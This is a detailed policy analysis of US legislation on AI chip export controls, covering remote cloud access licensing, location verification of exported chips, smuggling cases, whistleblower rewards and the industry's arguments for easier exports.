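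Senators Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), or S. 3519, in December 2025. It has the same name as the House bill but is much narrower.

| | H.R. 8152, as passed in 2024 | H.R. 2683, as introduced in 2025 | H.R. 2683, as passed in 2026 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Those on the Commerce Control List | Any under US jurisdiction | Any under US jurisdiction | Those on the Commerce Control List |
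| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Persons and organizations linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Services | Any network connection | Any network connection, or other access BIS names | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Risk | Use "may pose" a serious risk | No test | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
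| State of mind | None stated | None stated | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | None stated |
| End date | None | None | None | 10 years after enactment |

### What the House bill would let BIS do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, the version of H.R. 2683 that passed in January 2026, counts a use as remote access only if it meets all of these conditions:

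- A foreign person gains access to an item under US jurisdiction.
- The access is through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The secretary of commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The definition covers only access from another location, so BIS could not use it to regulate people working on site. For example, the engineers who carried their data to Malaysia could have plugged their drives into the servers and worked inside the building. The clause that Lawler dropped in 2025 would have let BIS cover such cases.

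The risk test would be easy to meet, because "could pose" requires only a possibility and the bill sets no standard of evidence. The secretary could apparently make one determination for all B200s without examining each customer. ECRA's exemption from judicial review would probably cover the decision. S. 3519 has a harder test, because it refers to use that "has demonstrated" a serious risk. Under a strict reading, BIS would have to wait for evidence of harm before it could act.

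After a determination, BIS could require a license for remote access, attach conditions, refuse applications and investigate violations, as it does for exports. ECRA's maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For willful violations, courts can impose fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. BIS could also bar a violator from remotely using controlled items or providing access to them.

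The words about state of mind appear to exclude accidents that happen despite reasonable care. This would matter in civil cases, because BIS can normally fine an exporter who did not know a shipment was illegal. Criminal liability would not change, since under the bill the definition does not reduce what prosecutors have to prove about a defendant's state of mind.

The drafting protects cloud providers less than it first seems to, because the wording describes the foreign customer's access rather than the provider's conduct. If a Chinese company deceives a provider by renting through a shell company, the customer's access is still purposeful, and the provider might face a civil penalty even though it was neither reckless nor negligent. BIS could prevent this by protecting providers who carry out specified checks, but the bill does not require it to.

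BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, including the risk each rule addresses and its likely effect on the US economy, but it would not need their approval. Unlike the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would take decisions away from the executive branch, this bill would give the executive branch a new power. An administration that wanted American cloud companies to have Chinese customers could choose not to use it.

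### What BIS did without the bill

When he introduced S. 3519, Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said that people could train AI models on advanced American chips and that BIS had "no authority to require a license." FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) makes the same point and calls for applying the same rules to cloud access as to physical shipments.

BIS has since used its power over the chips to control some rentals. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries. The Commerce Department attributed the change to "rapid advancements in cloud computing," according to a Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China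 To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026).

Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect on November 19, but Inquisitr describes a 90-day wait. Both could be right if BIS put the rule in force immediately and gave companies until mid-February 2027 to comply.

Controls on shipments work well against growing data centers, which need new chips, but less well against chips already installed, because the owner needs nothing more from BIS to keep renting them out. They also do not apply when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both cases and would let BIS penalize the customer as well as the chips' owner. McCormick's statement is still largely right about access itself, but BIS can do more about overseas rentals than he suggested.

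### What the defense bill would add

Sponsors have repeatedly tried to attach the measure to the annual defense bill. McCormick and Wyden filed an amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2026 version, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. In June 2026, Lawler offered the House-passed text as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 bill. The amendment would have given BIS authority over rentals without banning any.

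That month, researchers and advocates endorsed the Remote Access Security Act in a joint letter, FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). They also asked Congress to prohibit companies affiliated with China from using advanced American computing power remotely, and to require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Neither version of the bill contains these requirements.

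McCormick's remote access language was among the chip measures under discussion for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* listed three bills as part of the Senate package, and his was not one of them. Negotiators had not released a final text by December 4. If they follow S. 3519, BIS will gain a narrower power than the House bill would give it, and that power will expire after 10 years. Neither chamber's remote access bill contains a direct ban or a duty to verify customers.

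Another part of the package mentions remote access. Senator Jim Banks says that his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify, before it approves a license for less advanced chips, that the export will not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties. That condition concerns chips sold to countries of concern, so it would not apply to an American-owned data center in Malaysia.

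### One rental in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia with 1,000 B200s already installed. A Shanghai company asks to rent all of them for six months to train a model for online shopping, and the provider knows of no military connection.

Under the rules in force in early December 2026, the rental itself needs no license, because it is not an export and the catch-all controls do not apply to a shopping model. But if BIS regards 1,000 B200s as significant computing power, the November rule would require a license for further chips going to that data center. The provider could lose more from a delay to its expansion than it would earn from the Shanghai company.

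The House bill would change nothing until the commerce secretary made a determination about risk and BIS issued a rule. If the rule required a license for any company headquartered in China to use a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the provider would have to apply for one. BIS could refuse, or approve the rental on the condition that the provider monitor how the customer used the chips. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, the contract would be worth about $17.5 million, and the maximum civil penalty for proceeding without a license would be twice that, about $35 million.

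**Under defense bill language based on S. 3519**, the Shanghai company would count as a foreign person of concern, and a rental of raw computing power would count as a cloud infrastructure service. But the secretary would have to determine that such use had demonstrated a serious risk. A shopping model is very different from the bill's examples, which include models that help people build weapons and models that evade human control. Those are only examples, so the secretary could rely on other evidence, such as military use of similar models.

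American ownership makes little difference under either bill. Both apply to the chip, and BIS claims jurisdiction over American products wherever they are, so a Malaysian owner of the same B200s would need the same license.

### Whether providers can know their customers

A cloud provider sees an account name, a payment method and a network address. A Chinese company could register a business in Singapore and use a bank and server there. To find the real customer, the provider would have to investigate who owns the business. To learn whether the customer was training a dangerous model, it might have to inspect the customer's private work. Latham & Watkins warns that the bill could substantially increase the compliance burden, depending on how broad BIS made its rules. The law firm advises companies to consider screening customers, tracking their locations and keeping records of access.

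Supporters can answer that the most important rentals are hard to hide. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a customer has to reserve them together, often for weeks. BIS could require checks only for rentals above a certain size. A company that split an order for 1,000 chips among 20 providers to avoid the checks would lose the fast connections that large-scale training depends on.

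A size limit on rented computing would be less effective for inference. Twenty groups of 50 chips can serve users almost as well as one group of 1,000, so a company could stay below the limit at every provider. Remote access controls would probably slow the training of new models more than the use of existing ones.

Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a lighter measure in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would place little burden on providers, but it would rely on them to volunteer information about paying customers. S. 3519 keeps the licensing power and, to limit the burden, requires a public report within a year on protecting privacy and reducing compliance costs.

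### Whether the scope is too broad

The House bill covers any item under US jurisdiction and any foreign person. It would let BIS require a license for a German engineer who uses American design software on a server in Virginia, for example, though supporters talk about Chinese companies and AI chips. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS's rules could cover many technologies besides chips. A foreign company choosing a cloud provider today cannot know whether it will need a license in three years.

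Supporters of the broad wording reply that the Export Control Reform Act already lets the president control the export of almost any American product, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaves most of them unrestricted. They add that broad wording goes out of date more slowly than a list of chips, and that the commerce secretary has to find a serious risk before BIS can act.

The Senate bill removes most of this uncertainty by naming four countries and limiting the power to items on the control list. But it covers only infrastructure services, in which the customer rents raw computing power and installs its own software. Providers also sell platform services, in which the customer uploads data and the provider's tools train a model on it. A Chinese company might avoid the controls by moving its work to such a service. Congress could cover platform services too, and combine the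 Senate bill's list of countries with the House bill's risk test. Combining them would protect customers in friendly countries and let BIS act before harm occurs.

### Whether the business would go elsewhere

American cloud companies could lose Chinese customers to foreign competitors, along with revenue that helps pay for new data centers. The loss would be largest if the controls applied only to American companies, as they would have under the CLOUD AI Act. Under the newer bills, a foreign cloud company with Nvidia chips would face the same requirement as an American one. Chinese customers could avoid it only by renting chips outside US jurisdiction, such as Chinese-made ones, which are scarce.

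Enforcement would still be uneven. BIS can easily investigate and fine a large American company, but a small operator in Southeast Asia may ignore letters from BIS. The agency could then refuse that operator licenses for new chips, which would matter as long as the operator wanted to grow.

Opponents can also argue that a rental is safer than a sale, because a provider can cut off a customer in minutes and keep records of its use, while nobody can recall an H200 already shipped to China. If rentals became harder while BIS kept approving H200 exports, some Chinese companies might buy chips instead of renting them, and the United States would lose the ability to cut off their access.

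The ability to cut off access is most useful for inference, because the customer needs the chips every day. It is much less useful for training, because a customer who has downloaded the finished model's weights can still run the model on other chips after losing access.

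## Requiring location checks on exported chips

A ban on selling chips to China works only if the chips American companies sell elsewhere stay there. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 and S. 1705) would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that they do. The first version would have required AI chips to have location verification before export to any foreign country. Later versions would also accept on-site inspections or a trusted owner's statement that it still has all its chips. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report smuggling.

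### The evidence of smuggling

On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired to sell Chinese buyers "billions of dollars' worth" of servers with restricted chips. According to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency.

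Six days later, the department announced a case against two Americans and a Chinese national over an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 per chip, close to the price of an eight-chip server, so the 600 may refer to servers. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites news reports of other large deals. The New York Times reported on a vendor arranging a shipment worth over $100 million in Shenzhen, and Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

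The House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had used advanced Nvidia chips, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026). That alone does not prove smuggling, since DeepSeek has said it trained an earlier model on Nvidia's H800, which was legal to sell in China until late 2023. Reuters later alleged that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites that story, along with a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025.

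The known cases set only a minimum. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts more than ten schemes that prosecutors or journalists have exposed, in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) build on those reports with statistical models of how much smuggling nobody has detected:

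Total smuggled = chips detected ÷ (1 − share that stays hidden)

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because the evidence does not show what share goes undetected. If investigators have found 50,000 chips, for example, the total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden and 500,000 if 90% does. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. That is about half the number of H200-equivalent chips that Khawam thinks China could buy legally under the January 2026 rule, though many smuggled chips may be weaker or stronger than an H200.

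Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On December 3, 2026, after returning as chief executive, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also questioned him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that news reports have linked to possible diversion (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

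A chip may pass from a factory in Taiwan to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them could divert it. BIS uses trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers to look for diversion. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate reveals little about where the chips go after someone unpacks them.

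### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill a week later with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who has designed chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification, using techniques feasible at the time of enactment. License holders would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department would also have a year to study further safeguards, including ways to check what a chip is computing and to change how a smuggled chip works.

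In August 2025 Huizenga drafted a softer version for the fiscal 2026 defense bill. It extended the first deadline to a year and listed inspections as an acceptable method. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a text with both changes. Huizenga said the text had benefited from industry feedback and technical assistance from the Trump administration, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June he offered another version as an amendment to the House defense bill for fiscal 2027.

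| | As introduced, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, after a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| What the check must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | The same, as far as it fits the report's recommendations |
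| Inspections or inventories instead of a mechanism in the chip | Not listed as an option | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reports to BIS | Required from license holders with credible information about diversion or tampering | Required when a check cannot rule out diversion | Optional for the department to require when a check cannot rule out diversion |
| Study of further safeguards | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
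| Imposing those safeguards | Mandatory if the department finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

If the June text became law on December 31, 2026, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress by July 29, 2027, propose a rule by September 27 and issue the final rule by the end of 2027. Its first study of further safeguards would be due at the end of 2028, and it could wait until the end of 2030 to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, considers such deadlines far too long and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them. A willing administration could act before the deadlines.

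The choice of methods may matter more than the deadlines. The June text names three:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organization the department considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- an exchange of signals between the chip and a trusted server

The department could approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Japan might only have to submit statements, while a new company in Malaysia might have to run location software on every chip, which would match the burden to the risk. But an administration that disliked the requirement could accept paperwork almost everywhere, so no chip would have to report its location.

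The later texts also define the problem more narrowly. The first version required reports about chips that went to the wrong user in any country. The June version covers chips that illegally reach a destination of concern, which means China, another country under a US arms embargo or any country the department adds. If a Malaysian buyer secretly handed its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, the transfer could break export rules, but the chips would pass the check.

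None of these texts would apply to chips already in China, and location checks would not stop every form of diversion. FDD Action cites the TSMC-made chips found inside a Huawei processor, but software on Nvidia's products could not have detected those, and the June text exempts companies that only manufacture chips.

On December 4, 2026, Faisal described the defense bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring," which suggests that negotiators kept the choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the measure, said every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to," but a rule that relied on inventories would not tag chips this way.

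### How a reply time reveals a chip's location

The signal method, often called ping-based or delay-based verification, works because no signal can travel faster than light. Suppose Nvidia wants to confirm that a chip it sold to a Malaysian company is still in Malaysia:

1. Nvidia sets up a trusted server at a known location, such as Singapore.
2. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
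3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the holder of that chip's key.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

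Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 8 ÷ 2 × 200 = 800 km from Singapore. It therefore cannot be in Hainan, an island in southern China almost 2,000 km away, because a round trip there would take about 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. Radio waves travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond in air, but a radio link would raise the maximum distance to only 1,200 km.

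A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), this is largely why the method is harder to fake than GPS, whose radio signals a forger can imitate. The paper also finds that chipmakers could probably add it through software alone, at relatively low cost.

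A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less than a fast one. Cables do not run in straight lines, and network equipment and the chip itself add delays. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 30 milliseconds to answer, the formula would only show that it was within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes much of southern China. The server could repeat the test and keep the fastest time, or a closer server could run it. Using several servers can also narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance of each one.

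To check a chip near a border, the server has to be very close to it. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would need to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centers in the same city.

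### What BIS would learn

In Reuters's *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says BIS has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. He says location checks would let the agency set aside chips that almost certainly have not gone to China and focus on the rest.

Many of the chips that stop replying to location checks would not have been smuggled. Suppose smugglers have taken 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and all 1,000 have stopped replying. If 3% of the other chips are also not replying because of repairs or network faults, BIS has about 4,000 unresponsive chips, and only a quarter of them are in smugglers' hands. A group of 1,000 chips from one buyer that stopped replying in the same week would stand out from scattered faults, but BIS would still need investigators to find out what had happened.

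A skilled smuggler might also extract a chip's secret key and load it onto another computer in Malaysia, which would then reply quickly in the chip's place. Extracting thousands of keys would be harder than forging paperwork, but one flaw in the software could expose the keys of many chips at once.

CSET's researchers compared five categories of method on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Physical inspections and ping-based checks passed, while video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory management tools failed on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, varying assumptions such as the amount of smuggling, costs and detection rates. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario, though this might not hold for costs or detection rates outside the ranges tested. Feldgoise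 still wants inspections as a follow-up, because ping-based checks have serious limitations.

In the alleged Super Micro scheme, an inspector who only counted machines and read labels might have accepted the dummy servers, but a dummy without the right key could not have signed a random number sent by a server. A careful inspector could turn the machines on and test their chips, but that would cost more. Rehman adds that the committee text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a buyer could prepare for them.

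The defense bill would accept "inventory monitoring." This could mean on-site inventories, which passed CSET's assessment along with one other method, or software that lists a customer's chips, which CSET considers insecure.

### Whether chipmakers can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

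Nvidia's own product soon provided better evidence than Foster's recollection. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server reports and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

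That largely answers the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. It is weaker evidence that the software can catch smugglers, who would try to disable or deceive it. The announced requirement also covers only neoclouds, and Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia can change its policy at any time, and the policy does not bind AMD or other chip designers. A statute would cover them all, though the June text would let the Commerce Secretary waive the requirement if it harmed American competitiveness and two other conditions were met. Huang testified that no company could stop smuggling alone.

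Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases, and it would not reveal a Chinese company that rents the chip over the internet. The article's other objection, that real-time tracking of chips is not feasible at scale, is weaker because the bill does not require continuous tracking, and occasional replies to a server are much easier to collect.

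### Kill switches, trust and cost

Critics fear that a feature for locating chips could become a kill switch, a way to disable them remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or secret access and argued that such features would be dangerous because hackers could target them.

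The ping method only requires a server to send a chip a number and time the reply, so it doesn't need the ability to turn the chip off. Like any networked software, the software for this method could contain a flaw that lets an attacker into a data center, so chipmakers would need to keep it small and let outside experts test it. A site that keeps its chips off the internet for security could use inspections instead, if the Commerce Department allowed it.

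The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip. But it doesn't prohibit such requirements, and another clause preserves the department's existing powers, so BIS might try to use those to require a kill switch. Congress could reassure buyers more by banning mandatory kill switches, without interfering with location checks.

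Foreign buyers might also object to American surveillance of their data centers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in US technology, and whether they can replace enforcement by institutions. The reply time itself reveals little, because the seller usually knows where a large customer's data center is. But the bill would also let the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported AI chip. Rehman wants to make that record mandatory, which would help investigators but worry customers concerned about privacy. The June text requires the proposed rule to address countries whose laws restrict data transfers.

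Supporters respond that reliable checks could make it easier for those customers to buy chips. If the US government could confirm that chips sold to the Gulf or Southeast Asia stayed there, it would have less reason to limit sales to those regions. The June text requires the department to include any recommendations for relaxing export controls in its reports to Congress, but it does not require the department to relax them. Buyers would therefore have to accept the checks before knowing whether licensing would become easier.

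Companies that already verify locations in other markets also support the bill. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that export controls should verify that chips arrive where they should, instead of trusting that they do. GeoComply sells location verification, so it could profit from the mandate, but its business shows that companies can run such checks commercially. Checking chips in data centers is a different problem from checking consumers' phones and computers, because a smuggler may own the building, the network and every machine in it.

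Nobody has published a final cost for the requirement, which depends on the rules the department writes. The cost of developing software is spread over many chips, while inspectors have to visit each site repeatedly. The June text requires a cost analysis before the rule is issued and limits the mandate to data center products. The mandate does not apply to chips inside the United States.

### Paying people who report smuggling

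The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would rely on informants instead of software. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. It would create a program at BIS similar to the one the Securities and Exchange Commission uses for financial fraud. People whose information led to a penalty for an export violation could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. They could report anonymously, and the bill would protect them from employer retaliation.

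In a case involving $170 million of chips, the maximum civil penalty would be $340 million, twice the value of the transaction. If BIS imposed and collected the full amount, an informant could receive between $34 million and $102 million, more than most smuggling jobs pay a warehouse manager or accountant to keep quiet.

Informants can also reveal what a location check would miss. A worker who saw someone move labels onto dummy servers would know that the owner meant to deceive inspectors, and might know who bought the real machines. Informants could also report the secret transfer of a server within Kuala Lumpur, or smuggling that began before the Chip Security Act took effect. Their evidence could help BIS decide which chips to investigate first among those that don't respond to location checks.

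Rewards work less well when BIS cannot collect the penalty. The government can collect from an American manufacturer's assets, but a shell company in Hong Kong may have closed before BIS fines it. American protections against retaliation would also do little for an employee in China or Malaysia, who could be arrested for helping a foreign government. The program would probably work best against schemes that involve an American company or someone willing to leave the country where the smuggling took place.

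## The case for presidential discretion and easier exports

Opponents of the chip bills want the president to keep deciding which chips China may buy, and they want American companies to sell more freely to other countries. These opponents include senior Trump administration officials, Nvidia and the semiconductor industry's trade association. They argue that chips are useful in negotiations with China, that American companies should keep their foreign markets, that export revenue pays for research, and that limits set by the United States alone send buyers to other suppliers.

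### Chips as a bargaining tool

A president negotiating with China needs something to offer, and China has strong leverage of its own because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for several of them. The United States responded in late May by restricting sales of chip design software to China, and lifted those restrictions in early July, after China agreed to allow more magnet exports. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip," and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales to the agreement on magnets.

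This episode is good evidence for presidential discretion. The two governments reached their agreement within weeks, and Congress could hardly have amended a statute in that time.

But the agreement did not last. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths. It suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed companies. Critics can reasonably say that China was trading the same concession again. Trump's H200 decision that December is weaker evidence of a bargain. MeriTalk reports that he limited sales to "approved customers" and said that Xi had responded positively. He did not announce any Chinese concession in return.

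The bills would also leave the president much to bargain with, including tariffs, chip design software and the affiliates rule. Under S. 4456, the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act, the president could still offer H200s after notifying Congress.

The argument against a Blackwell ban therefore holds only if China would make a lasting concession for Blackwell chips that it would not make for anything else. The 2025 exchanges do not show that it would, because they involved software, a much weaker chip and a rule about corporate ownership.

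### Holding foreign markets

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes AI as five layers, which from the bottom up are energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a public interview, he argues that American companies "can't concede the market" in China to Huawei.

Huang argues that if Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will have to write software for Chinese ones instead of using CUDA, the platform Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips. He says half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, so many new tools and models could then run best on Huawei's hardware. Huawei could sell its chips abroad together with those tools and models, and customers would find it hard to leave because moving a large program to another company's chips takes time and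 money.

Huang sees a precedent in 5G mobile networks. Huawei built its scale in a home market of about a billion phone users, then sold its equipment to countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure program. Huang expects an "AI Belt and Road" to follow. Lutnick put the argument more bluntly in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, told senators in May 2025 that other technologies would fill the gap if the rest of the world could not adopt American ones.

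Supporters of restrictions reply that China intends to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. Pottinger (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Xi had instructed the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies and later called for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors. He added that China set aside nearly $70 billion in December 2025 to subsidize its chip industry. A government that spends this much on replacements may let its companies buy Nvidia's chips for a few years, during which they could train better models, and then make them switch to Chinese ones.

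Another objection to Huang's argument is that selling chips to China could help the United States in one of his layers but hurt it in another. He considers the United States several generations ahead in chips, but only about six months ahead in the best models and well behind China in open-source ones. Chip sales would help Nvidia keep its position in chips, but they would also give Chinese developers more computing power for the open models they use to compete with American companies around the world.

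The argument depends on whether Chinese customers would keep using American technology if they could buy it, despite their government's efforts to make them switch. It is stronger for countries such as Indonesia or Saudi Arabia, whose governments are not trying to replace American chips with their own, so it supports easier exports to partners more than sales to China. But the current bills would allow sales to independent companies in those countries.

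### Export revenue and research

Chip design is expensive, and companies pay for it largely out of sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts research spending at close to a fifth of the American industry's revenue. Supporters of easier exports argue that a company that loses its sales in China has less to spend on its next chip, while its Chinese competitor has more. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Huang's 2025 complaint that a $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry."

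Nvidia's accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the last before the government halted H20 sales, allow a rough test. The company had $17.1 billion of revenue from China, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75%:

Gross profit from China = $17.1 billion × 0.75 = about $12.8 billion

Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development that year, and its Chinese business earned almost that much. But the company's operating profit, after research spending, was $81.5 billion. Without China, that profit would still have been almost $69 billion, enough to pay for the same research several times over.

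In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold hardly any H20s, yet its research spending rose to $4.7 billion, from $3.4 billion a year earlier. The company was selling more chips outside China, which supports the view of Gregory Allen of CSIS that other customers would buy the chips that China could not.

The argument is stronger for AMD. The company estimated that new export controls would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue in 2025. At its 2024 gross margin of about 49%, that is roughly $740 million of gross profit, or nearly two-fifths of its 2024 operating profit of $1.9 billion. A loss of that size could force a company to cut projects.

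This argument assumes that money limits how much research American chip companies do. That was false for Nvidia in 2025 and plausible for AMD. It could become true for Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell, because the company would then have chips with no other buyers. The government's 25% fee on H200 sales also leaves less money for research.

### Buyers who turn to other suppliers

Export limits work poorly when customers can buy the same goods elsewhere. Congress acknowledged this in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and American satellite makers experienced it after 1998.

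David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, applied the argument to chips in September 2025, warning that China was quickly becoming less dependent on American chips, according to Akin. He urged the government to ease export controls so American companies could sell more widely, especially to allies, and said the United States otherwise risked losing the AI race to Huawei and China. The administration also argued that the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal would burden foreign buyers and drive them toward Chinese suppliers, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*.

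Huang objects to performance limits on chips for China as well as to bans. Before meeting senators in December 2025, he said such limits would push buyers away without slowing China's progress, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. In May 2026, he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and already exporting its technology, as quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

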